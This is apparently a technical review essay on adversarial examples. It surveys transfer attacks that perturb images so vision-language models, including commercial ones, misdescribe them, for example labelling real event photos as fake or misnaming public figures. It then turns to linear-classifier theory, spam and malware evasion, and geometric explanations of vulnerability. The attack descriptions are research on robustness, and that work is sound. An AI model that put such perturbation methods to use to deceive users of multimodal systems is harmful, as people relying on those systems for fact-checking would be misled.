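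In the last row of the table, the budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with anything, including a black rectangle, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. The weak attack probably explains part of this score, but some of the questions may also be easy to guess without the picture. The scoring was also lenient, since it accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one.

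The losses in the table are therefore probably much too small. Fox and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study in which Schlarmann and Hein controlled the captions of an older open model, OpenFlamingo, with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, ran 1,000-step attacks on Gemma-3 4B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. They used 100 images per setting and L-infinity budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, or about half a pixel-intensity level to just over one. At the low end, the models' descriptions of the images kept roughly the same meaning. At the high end, the descriptions changed enough to separate strong attacks from weak ones. Qwen's changed most and Gemma's least. The team compared each description with the one the model gave before the attack but did not check whether either was correct,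 so the results do not measure loss of accuracy.

### Commercial models

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outside researchers mostly rely on transfer. They use PGD to perturb a photograph until its embeddings in several public image encoders are close to those of a target image or phrase. They then send the photograph to the commercial model. The attack works if that model's own encoder responds similarly.

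Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used standard PGD, mostly at a budget of 8/255. They perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models to verify each photograph five times. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. These percentages are rough because they come from only eight photographs.

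In a larger test, they made 90 images by perturbing photographs of ten public figures, each towards the other nine. The four models they tested failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the attacker's choice in only 22% to 54%. It is much easier to make a model wrong than to make it give a particular wrong answer. (The team left out the GPT and Claude models because they decline to identify people.)

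Jia, Qin and colleagues report the newest results in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). In August 2026 they tested five commercial models on 1,000 pairs of images, with a larger budget of 16/255, trying to make each model describe the first image of a pair as if it were the second. Their attack succeeded in 55.7% to 61.4% of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. There seems to be no public test yet of the strongest models of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

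Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. On the same pairs, the attack had succeeded in 69.6% of cases on GPT-5.5, 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the success rate fell for GPT and Claude but rose for Gemini. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred perturbations better than small GPT-4.1 models. The greater resistance may be real progress, or the newer encoders may simply have less in common with the public ones.

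These success rates depend heavily on the scoring. Jia and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o, to rate how similar the description of the perturbed image was to that of the target, and counted any score of at least 0.5 as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also gives results for a threshold of 0.9, where its best attack succeeded in only 3.3% to 15.0% of cases. FOA, an older attack that appears in both papers, succeeded against GPT-5.4 29.6% of the time at the lower threshold and 0.6% at the higher one. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the threshold probably accounts for most of the gap. Neither threshold is clearly right. A description that scores 0.6 may still be badly wrong about the original photograph, even if it isn't exactly what the attacker intended.

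Small samples can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Jia and colleagues chose some of their attack's settings by testing it on 100 pairs against six earlier commercial models. Against those models, the final version averaged 85.5% on the 100 pairs and 75.0% on all 1,000.

### What people notice

Researchers often call their perturbations imperceptible because they looked at the images and saw nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead describe their attacks as "not fully imperceptible". Even at 4/255 or 8/255, perturbations built against their public encoders tend to contain visible features, which can stand out in high-resolution images. They suggest that these features may partly explain why the perturbations transfer so well.

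Perturbing an image to make a network predict a particular class can also shift people's answers towards that class, by a small but measurable amount. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found this effect when they showed people perturbed images for less than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found it with no time limit, when they asked people which of two images looked more like, for example, a cat.

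A perturbation can influence a person's judgement even when the person would not say the picture had been altered. "Imperceptible" can mean that people cannot detect the change, that they still name the object correctly, or that the change has no effect on them at all. The usual evidence supports the second meaning and sometimes the first, but the third is false for at least some perturbations. People are still far more robust than networks on these images, since a perturbation that only slightly shifts people's forced choices between two pictures can completely change a network's answer.

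### From laboratory to deployed system

A laboratory success rate measures how often attacks work under the experimenters' conditions. Carlini and Wagner had full access to DeepSpeech. Jia and colleagues always used the same prompt, which asked for a description of at most 25 words, whereas real users ask other questions. Such conditions can matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255, presumably because the models could read the name on the box. Long answers can also give an attack away. Asked about a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes, Grok recommended them as Nike Air Jordans, which an attentive user would notice.

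A deployed system may also process the image before the model receives it. On the 100-pair test, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. But *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing a perturbed image of a panda as a dog through their normal browser interfaces. These selected examples show that the attack can work on consumer products, but not how often it does.

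A wrong label also does not necessarily lead to an accident. A car whose classifier misreads a stop sign in 84.8% of video frames might still stop at the junction, because it may also use a map, other sensors and its record of earlier frames.

Laboratory success rates can also understate the danger, because an attacker can prepare several versions of an image, test them privately and publish only one that works. The lowest success rate in the public-figure test was 22%. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, at least one of five versions would work about 71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their own rates as lower bounds.

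None of these experiments measures how often anyone carries out such an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples have had little effect on real-world security for more than a decade, and that attackers can often get the same result by simpler means. They expect this to change as people start relying on vision-language models to check facts and compare products, because users can't tell that the model is responding to a different picture. But they still describe such real-world attacks as something that might start to happen.

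## Linear classifiers and the adding up of small changes

A few lines of algebra give the exact robust accuracy of a linear classifier, but not of a deep network, so the linear classifier is the easiest simple method for testing the critics' claim.

### The worst change to a weighted sum

Take two classes and a classifier that computes

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jx_j+b$$

and picks one class if the score s is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation v changes the score by w·v, whatever the image. Suppose the score is positive, so that the attacker wants to lower it. Under an L-infinity budget, the best change is the fast gradient sign step, in which each pixel lowers the score by epsilon times the size of its weight. Under an L2 budget, the best change points straight along w. The largest possible shifts are

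$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}|w\cdot v|=\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|,\qquad \max_{\|v\|_2\le\epsilon}|w\cdot v|=\epsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

and the image's margin is the budget at which the shift equals the score:

$$\text{L-infinity margin}=\frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_j|w_j|},\qquad \text{L2 margin}=\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

The robust accuracy is the fraction of images that are classified correctly with a margin greater than epsilon. Limits on pixel values can only help the classifier, since a pixel that is already black can't get darker. The worst case is still easy to compute, because each pixel changes by as much as the limits allow.

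Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, the score is 2 and epsilon is 0.1. The worst change lowers the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, to −1.92, and flips the label. About half that epsilon would have been enough, because the margin is 2/39.2, or about 0.051. This is about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, each pixel still moves the score by 0.005, but these changes mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The worst change moves the score √784 = 28 times as far. A random change would flip the label only if its total landed about 14 standard deviations from the mean.

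In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that, for every linear classifier, random noise must be √d times as long as the worst-case change to do harm, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of input dimensions. They counted noise as harmful if it flipped the label in more than 1% of random directions. A bell-curve approximation then puts the ratio at √d/2.33, which is 12 for MNIST digits and 24 for CIFAR-10 images. Their measurements on linear support vector machines fit these ratios well. The average lengths were 0.97 for noise and 0.08 for adversarial perturbations on MNIST, and 0.94 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10.

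An attacker with only partial control of the direction can still succeed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions in a d-dimensional input space. Against a linear classifier, this attacker needs a change roughly √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. If m is 1% of d, the change must be about ten times as long. The same relation holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves only gently, which would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' networks tolerated so much Gaussian noise. Resistance to noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to an attacker, in both simple and deep models.

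### Spam filters and malware detectors

People were attacking linear classifiers long before anyone attacked AlexNet. For each word in a message, a naive Bayes spam filter takes the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It multiplies these ratios together, as if words occurred independently. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one weight per word, so the filter is a linear classifier.

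Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that get it through. A naive Bayes filter that anticipated these changes did much better than an ordinary one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested the simplest such attack, adding words typical of legitimate mail. Without any feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either a naive Bayes or a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter by adding 150 or fewer words. When the attacker could send test messages, 30 words were enough.

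The attack works the same way as the 784-pixel example, through many small contributions that all shift the score in the same direction. The thirty extra words are noticeable, and the attack has no L-infinity budget in the sense used for images, but anyone who reads the message would still recognize it as spam.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) came closer to the later work on images. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, published a few months before the AlexNet ostrich examples, they used gradient descent to evade linear and kernel support vector machines and small neural networks. Their main targets were detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker could only add content to a file, so that the malicious code kept working, but the detectors were still easy to evade. They also altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that a linear support vector machine labelled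 it 7. They had therefore already attacked support vector machines when Shalizi wrote in 2014 that someone should try it.

### Goodfellow's linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected extreme nonlinearity. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by at most epsilon can move the score by up to epsilon × m × n. This maximum grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than epsilon. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that aligns with its weights rather than to much stronger signals that don't.

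The argument about linear models could also apply to deep networks, because the popular kinds of unit are close to linear over most of their range, which makes them easier to train. If the whole network is also close to linear near an image, a perturbation computed from a linear approximation should fool it. The fast gradient sign method computes such a perturbation.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested such perturbations on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the perturbed ones. On all ten digits, softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, got 99.9% of the perturbed images wrong. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong.

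The deep network had the lowest error rate, but these figures can't reliably rank the models. The attack is exact for logistic regression but may miss perturbations that fool the maxout network, whose true error rate could be higher than 89.4%. The perturbations are also so large that every model misclassifies nearly every image, and smaller ones would have been more informative. The network was worse in that its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, against 79.3% for softmax regression.

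The perturbations on the linear model were also larger than necessary. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) notes that the published pictures of the attack have a noisy border, three to five pixels wide, where the weights are almost zero but the pixels still move by the full 0.25. A step along the gradient itself causes nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

The mistakes that different models share are better evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images to fool the deep maxout network, then ran softmax regression on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other nine digits. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, matched the maxout network only 54.3% of the time. The team concluded that linear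 behaviour is a major cause of shared mistakes, though not of all of them.

### Is high dimension to blame?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the linear explanation unconvincing. They pointed out that the perturbation's effect grows with the number of pixels, but the score grows in proportion. To show this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by about 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root mean square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so the extra dimensions did not make the images easier to attack.

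They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no meaningful adversarial perturbations. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the noise and sum the pixels in the right half. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which would also leave a person unable to identify the class.

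The objection is correct, but I think a narrower version of Goodfellow's argument still holds. Suppose each input averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. A classifier that uses one input is right 54% of the time. One that adds up 784 of them gets a total that averages 39.2 in one class and −39.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 14, and is right 99.7% of the time. Yet a shift of just over 0.05 in every input is still enough to move a typical example across the boundary. The extra inputs made the classifier more accurate but left this margin unchanged. Tanay and Griffin's experiment enlarged the digits, which adds no information, so it changed neither the accuracy nor the margin. Their black and white images also have a strong signal in every pixel that matters.

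Tanay and Griffin also objected that linear models suffer from a weaker type of adversarial example. The perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a deep network on photographs are invisible and look like noise. Szegedy and colleagues' results on digits also give the critics' claim some support, since one of their linear classifiers took a larger distortion to fool than their two plain networks did. But part of the contrast between digits and photographs comes from the images rather than the models, and separating the two effects would require a linear classifier that is accurate on photographs, which does not exist.

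### A limit on every linear classifier

Fawzi and colleagues' 2015 paper gives a reason to expect linear classifiers to do badly on hard images. Suppose a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes. Its average margin is then the average signed distance from the boundary, which works out at half the distance between the two class averages, measured along w. That can't exceed half the full distance between the averages. If the classifier makes errors, the bound needs an allowance for them. In its simplest form, with no constant term b, it is

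$$\text{average L2 margin}\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\big\|\mu_1-\mu_{-1}\big\|_2+2MR$$

where the μ are the average images of the two classes, M is the largest length an image can have and R is the error rate. Training appears nowhere in the formula. If the average aeroplane looks much like the average car, which is likely when both appear in every position and colour, no training method can make a linear classifier both accurate and robust.

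Fawzi and colleagues give an example with two classes of images, one containing a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. The vertical-line images are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by adding up the brightness, so slightly dimming a vertical-line image can make the classifier mislabel it. A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels together and so detect the direction of the line. For two-by-two-pixel images with a brightness offset of 0.05 per pixel, the linear classifier's margin is 0.1 and the quadratic classifier's is about 0.71. They concluded that the instability comes from classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. This conclusion is a problem for the critics, because it implies that the simplest model should be the least robust.

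They tested the prediction with support vector machines on two tasks, telling 4s from 5s and aeroplanes from cars, after scaling every image to length 1. The polynomial and Gaussian kernels make the boundary more flexible, and a narrower Gaussian makes it even more flexible.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average L2 margin | Planes and cars: test error | Planes and cars: average L2 margin |
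|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic kernel | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance to the nearest training image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the planes and cars.

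The prediction holds on digits, where the most flexible classifier had four times the margin of the linear one. On photographs, flexibility increased the margin by almost nothing. The nonlinear margins may also be too high, because the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The bound does little to explain the measured margin for planes and cars, which was 0.04. Its first term is only 0.06, but the linear classifier got 14.5% of the training images wrong, which adds an allowance of 0.29 and raises the bound to 0.35.

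A kernel machine is one of the simpler methods, so the table shows that some simple methods beat others. Fawzi and colleagues' evidence on deep networks is more limited. They trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, all with an error rate of about 35%, and found that the second layer increased the average margin considerably and the third only slightly. Two very deep networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, both had average margins of about 0.3% of the image's length. These networks are highly flexible, so a lack of flexibility can't be the whole cause of their small margins. The result is best read as a limit on what linear models can achieve, and it doesn't guarantee that more complex models will do better.

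### Perturbations that transfer between simple and deep models

If different methods learn similar weights, a perturbation built against one should fool another. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested this on MNIST with a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and nearest neighbours. They built perturbations against each method and tried the perturbed images on the other four, and on a majority vote of all five.

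Perturbations built against logistic regression transferred very well to other methods. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the resulting images, the decision tree 87.42% and the majority vote 44.14%. Across all sets of perturbed images, the decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the deep network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Nearest neighbours also resisted perturbations built against other methods fairly well.

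In a separate test, the team trained each method five times, using a different set of 10,000 digits each time. More than 94% of the perturbations built against one logistic regression model fooled the others, compared with at least 49% for the deep networks. The linear explanation predicts this, because a linear model has few ways to fit the digits and so learns nearly the same weights each time.

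The study is strong evidence that simple models are vulnerable, but it doesn't reliably show which method is most robust. The perturbations against the network and logistic regression were large, with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, about five times the margin in the 784-pixel example. The attack on the decision tree changed the image only about a tenth as much as the others, measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Any method tested on the tree's perturbations would look robust, which may explain the network's 0.82%. The attack on the network was probably weak too. The network's highest figure, 38.27%, seems to cover perturbations built against the network itself, but the same one-step attack at the same budget had fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network 89.4% of the time.

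The team also attacked commercial services that trained a classifier on a customer's data. Amazon's service used logistic regression, and its digit classifier was 92.17% accurate on clean images. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train their own logistic regression to imitate it. When they used this copy to perturb digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, 96.19% of the perturbed digits fooled Amazon's classifier. Choosing the simpler model for safety would not have protected a company against this attack.

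### Regularisation as training against perturbations

There is a respectable argument on the other side, and it is older than the argument about deep networks. Most people who train a support vector machine add a penalty on the length of w, called regularisation, to stop the model from fitting accidents of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker. In the compact notation of *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), adapted to the L2 norm, the two problems below have the same solution:

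$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|_2+\sum_{i}\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le c}\ \sum_{i}\big[1-y_i(w\cdot (x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]_+$$

Each label y is +1 or −1, and the plus sign on the bracket means that negative values count as zero. The bracket is the hinge loss, which is zero when an example is on the right side of the boundary with a score of at least 1. The first line is the ordinary support vector machine. The second has no penalty, but an attacker may shift the training examples by δ, with the shifts totaling at most c in size.

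This follows from the formula for the linear margin. Shifting an example by δ raises its loss by at most the length of w times the length of δ, so shifts with a total length of c can add at most c times the length of w. The attacker can reach this maximum by applying the entire shift to one example that is already on the wrong side of the boundary. The proof needs such an example, so the theorem requires training data that no linear boundary separates perfectly. The right penalty also depends on the norm used to measure the shifts. A penalty on the L2 length of w corresponds to L2 shifts, while protection against L-infinity shifts requires a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

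The attacker in the theorem is weaker than those in the rest of the literature, because all the training examples share one budget. With 2,000 examples, the attacker can move one of them by c or all of them by c/2,000 each. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they thought a separate worst case for every example made the classifier too cautious. But someone who perturbs images at test time can change each image by the full epsilon. To cover that case, c has to be at least 2,000 times epsilon, which is a heavy penalty.

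Goodfellow and colleagues derived the version with a separate budget for each example. For logistic regression with an L-infinity budget, the training loss becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1-y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

where the term with epsilon is the sum of the absolute weights times the budget, the same quantity as in the worst-case shift. (The published formula multiplies this term by y as well, which gives it the wrong sign for one of the classes.) An ordinary penalty on the weights applies however well the model is doing. In this formula the penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades for examples that the model already classifies with a wide margin.

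One can adjust a linear model's robustness with a single number and verify it exactly. Adjusting the same number helped a deep network much less. Goodfellow and colleagues penalized the absolute weights in the first layer of a maxout network. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the perturbation budget they used for adversarial training, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

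The adjustment can reduce accuracy in linear models too. Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation of a linear support vector machine on MNIST. With very little regularisation, the classifier overfitted the training digits and small perturbations could fool it. Perturbations had to be much larger to fool a heavily regularised classifier, but that classifier came close to simply comparing each image with the average 3 and the average 7, and it made more mistakes on clean digits than a less regularised one.

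## Explanations from geometry and from how networks store features

The linear explanation applies to any classifier that mostly adds up its inputs. Some researchers have looked for a broader cause in the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. If they are right, simpler methods should be as vulnerable as deep networks. Others attribute the vulnerability to the way a network packs information into its hidden layers, which would make methods without hidden layers more resistant.

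### Concentration of measure

In high dimensions, almost all of a solid ball's volume lies just under its surface. Shrinking a d-dimensional ball by a factor of 1 − t multiplies its volume by (1 − t)^d, so in a ball of radius 1 the share of the volume within t of the surface is

$$1-(1-t)^d$$

The outermost shell of a ball, one thousandth of the radius thick, holds 0.3% of the volume in three dimensions and 95% in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

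This is one case of a phenomenon called concentration of measure, but another case matters more for classifiers. If any region covering 1% of the surface of a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1 is expanded to include every surface point within 0.084 of it, it covers at least 99% of the surface, even though two random points on the surface are typically 1.41 apart.

Shalizi's Carnegie Mellon University notes sketch how this could produce adversarial examples. Suppose images are concentrated in this way, and a classifier labels a fair share of them "truck" and another fair share "panda". Expanding either set slightly makes it contain more than half of all images, so the two expanded sets overlap, and two small steps lead from a truck to a panda. Shalizi concedes that the argument is sketchy in this form, and it shows only that some truck is close to some panda. A stronger version treats all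 of a classifier's mistakes as one region. If that region holds 1% of the points on the ball's surface, nearly every correctly classified point is within 0.084 of a mistake. Neither version depends on layers or training, so both apply to a network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule alike.

Both versions assume that images are spread out enough for small expansions to cover most of them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) restates a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about the cube of all possible pixel values. It covers any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. Draw a random image from that class. The probability that the classifier gets it right and that no change of L2 length epsilon alters the answer is at most

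$$U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class, and U = 1 means an even spread over the cube. With an even spread and a budget of 1.74, at most about 7 images in a million would be safe.

But photographs are far from evenly spread. If all the images of a class fitted in a box covering a tenth of each pixel's range, U would be at least 10^3072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until epsilon reached about 47, roughly twice the typical distance between two random points in the cube (22.6). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about results for spheres and concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

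Human vision is also evidence against the assumption. A theorem about every classifier applies to people too, because they sort images into classes. If photographs were concentrated enough to make small adversarial perturbations unavoidable, people would misread slightly altered photographs as often as networks do.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, proposed a way to measure how concentrated a real dataset is. Among all regions that contain a given share of the images, they look for the one that gains the fewest images when expanded by the perturbation budget. A classifier that made all its mistakes in that region would be as robust as possible for its error rate. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated limits on robustness differ from what the best models achieve. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness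 Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calls the gap large and attributes to Mahloujifar and colleagues the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability. It adds that the true limit also depends on the labels, which concentration alone leaves out.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) obtained tighter estimates of concentration and called them strong evidence that it is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the benchmarks tested. These results don't rule out classifiers much more robust than today's networks, but they don't show how to train one.

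### Why random noise rarely crosses the boundary

Geometry is better at explaining why noise does so much less harm than a chosen change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, begin with a point at distance epsilon from a flat decision boundary. They add a random change, drawn evenly from a ball of radius delta, where delta is at least epsilon. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

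$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

In 3,072 dimensions, if delta is ten times the margin, this is about one in ten million.

They then build a simple model in which high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to an attacker all appear together. Each of two classes fills a solid ball of radius 1, and the classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Suppose the centres are 0.1 apart. In three dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely, and the classifier is right only about 54% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, it is right about 99.7% of the time, because almost all of each ball's volume lies very close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary.

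Nearly every point is close to the boundary for the same reason. A deliberately chosen change of length 0.1 makes the classifier wrong on about 99.7% of points, whereas random changes of length 0.5 raise its error rate only from about 0.3% to 0.7%. One direction works for the whole class, which is consistent with the success of the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found.

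Sutton and colleagues extend these results to more general data and to boundaries that bend by a limited amount. They find an exception when two half-balls touch along their flat faces. The typical distance to the boundary then shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps causing errors at a steady rate. So if the margin is small but nonzero, testing a classifier only with noise can miss its vulnerability.

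Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested real networks by training a separate one to tell apart each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The median test accuracy was 95.80%, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Their preprint describes searching up to an L2 length of 5, so the 90% figure is not a result for a standard budget. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When these were up to five times as long as the successful attack, at least one caused an error on 2.57% of the images. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 40.57%.

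The second figure is much higher than a flat boundary would allow. By the formula, 2,000 tries at ten times the margin should succeed on at most about 0.02% of images. The attack probably overstated the margins, because it moved each image along a single gradient direction. If the true margins were about 60% of the measured ones, a flat boundary would produce a figure close to 40%. Curved boundaries may also contribute. On ImageNet, where images have about 49 times as many dimensions, noise at ten times the attack's length caused errors on only 2.5% of images for one network and 1.4% for another.

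Training with random noise did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and cost them a lot of accuracy.

The framework applies to both simple and deep classifiers, but it assumes small margins without explaining them. In the two-ball model, the classes are so close together that no classifier, human or machine, could be both accurate and robust. Photographs of dogs and cats can't be that close, since people can still tell them apart after slight changes to the pixels. Something about the networks must therefore make their margins smaller than the images require.

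### The dimension of a network's classes

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. For "cat", the set includes many photographs of cats, but also any pattern of noise that the network confidently labels "cat". They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image, whatever it shows, is close to it.

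They can't list the whole set, so they sample it. Each sample starts as an image of pure random noise, and a search like PGD, but without a perturbation budget, raises the class's probability until it passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, mainly with the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λ are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally along n axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is n. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound because there are so few samples in so many dimensions.

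The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural images of a single class. The second measure was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. For a standard ImageNet network, the value was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it was more than 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of gibberish.

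A toy calculation links dimension to distance. Suppose that a class fills a d-dimensional ellipsoid inside a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and each adds a sixth to the squared distance. In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (With their radii, the formula gives about 11 for the latter, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) This is a large drop, but a squared distance of 50 is still an L2 length of about 7, four times the budget of 1.74. The toy model shows that dimension can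 matter without showing that it makes perturbations invisible.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images were farther from those manifolds. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for natural images. Samples from most classes looked like noise, but in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dogs and horses were recognisable. These classes had participation ratios of only 80, 133 and 140.

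This correlation can't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, because adversarial training, which most leading RobustBench networks use, could raise robust accuracy and reduce dimension separately. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional classes by some other means and see whether their robust accuracy rises. One network in the comparison has 43.21% robust accuracy even though its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which seems hard to reconcile with a simple causal explanation.

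The team's sampling method may also have produced part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, moving the noise a short distance produces an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and the resulting images keep almost all of the noise's variation. A high participation ratio may therefore partly reflect that short distance.

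The threshold of 0.9 would also exclude most cat photographs from a robust network's "cat" manifold, because robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% even to test images they classify correctly. Standard networks often give 95% or more. Rescaling a network's scores would change which images pass the threshold without changing its true robust accuracy.

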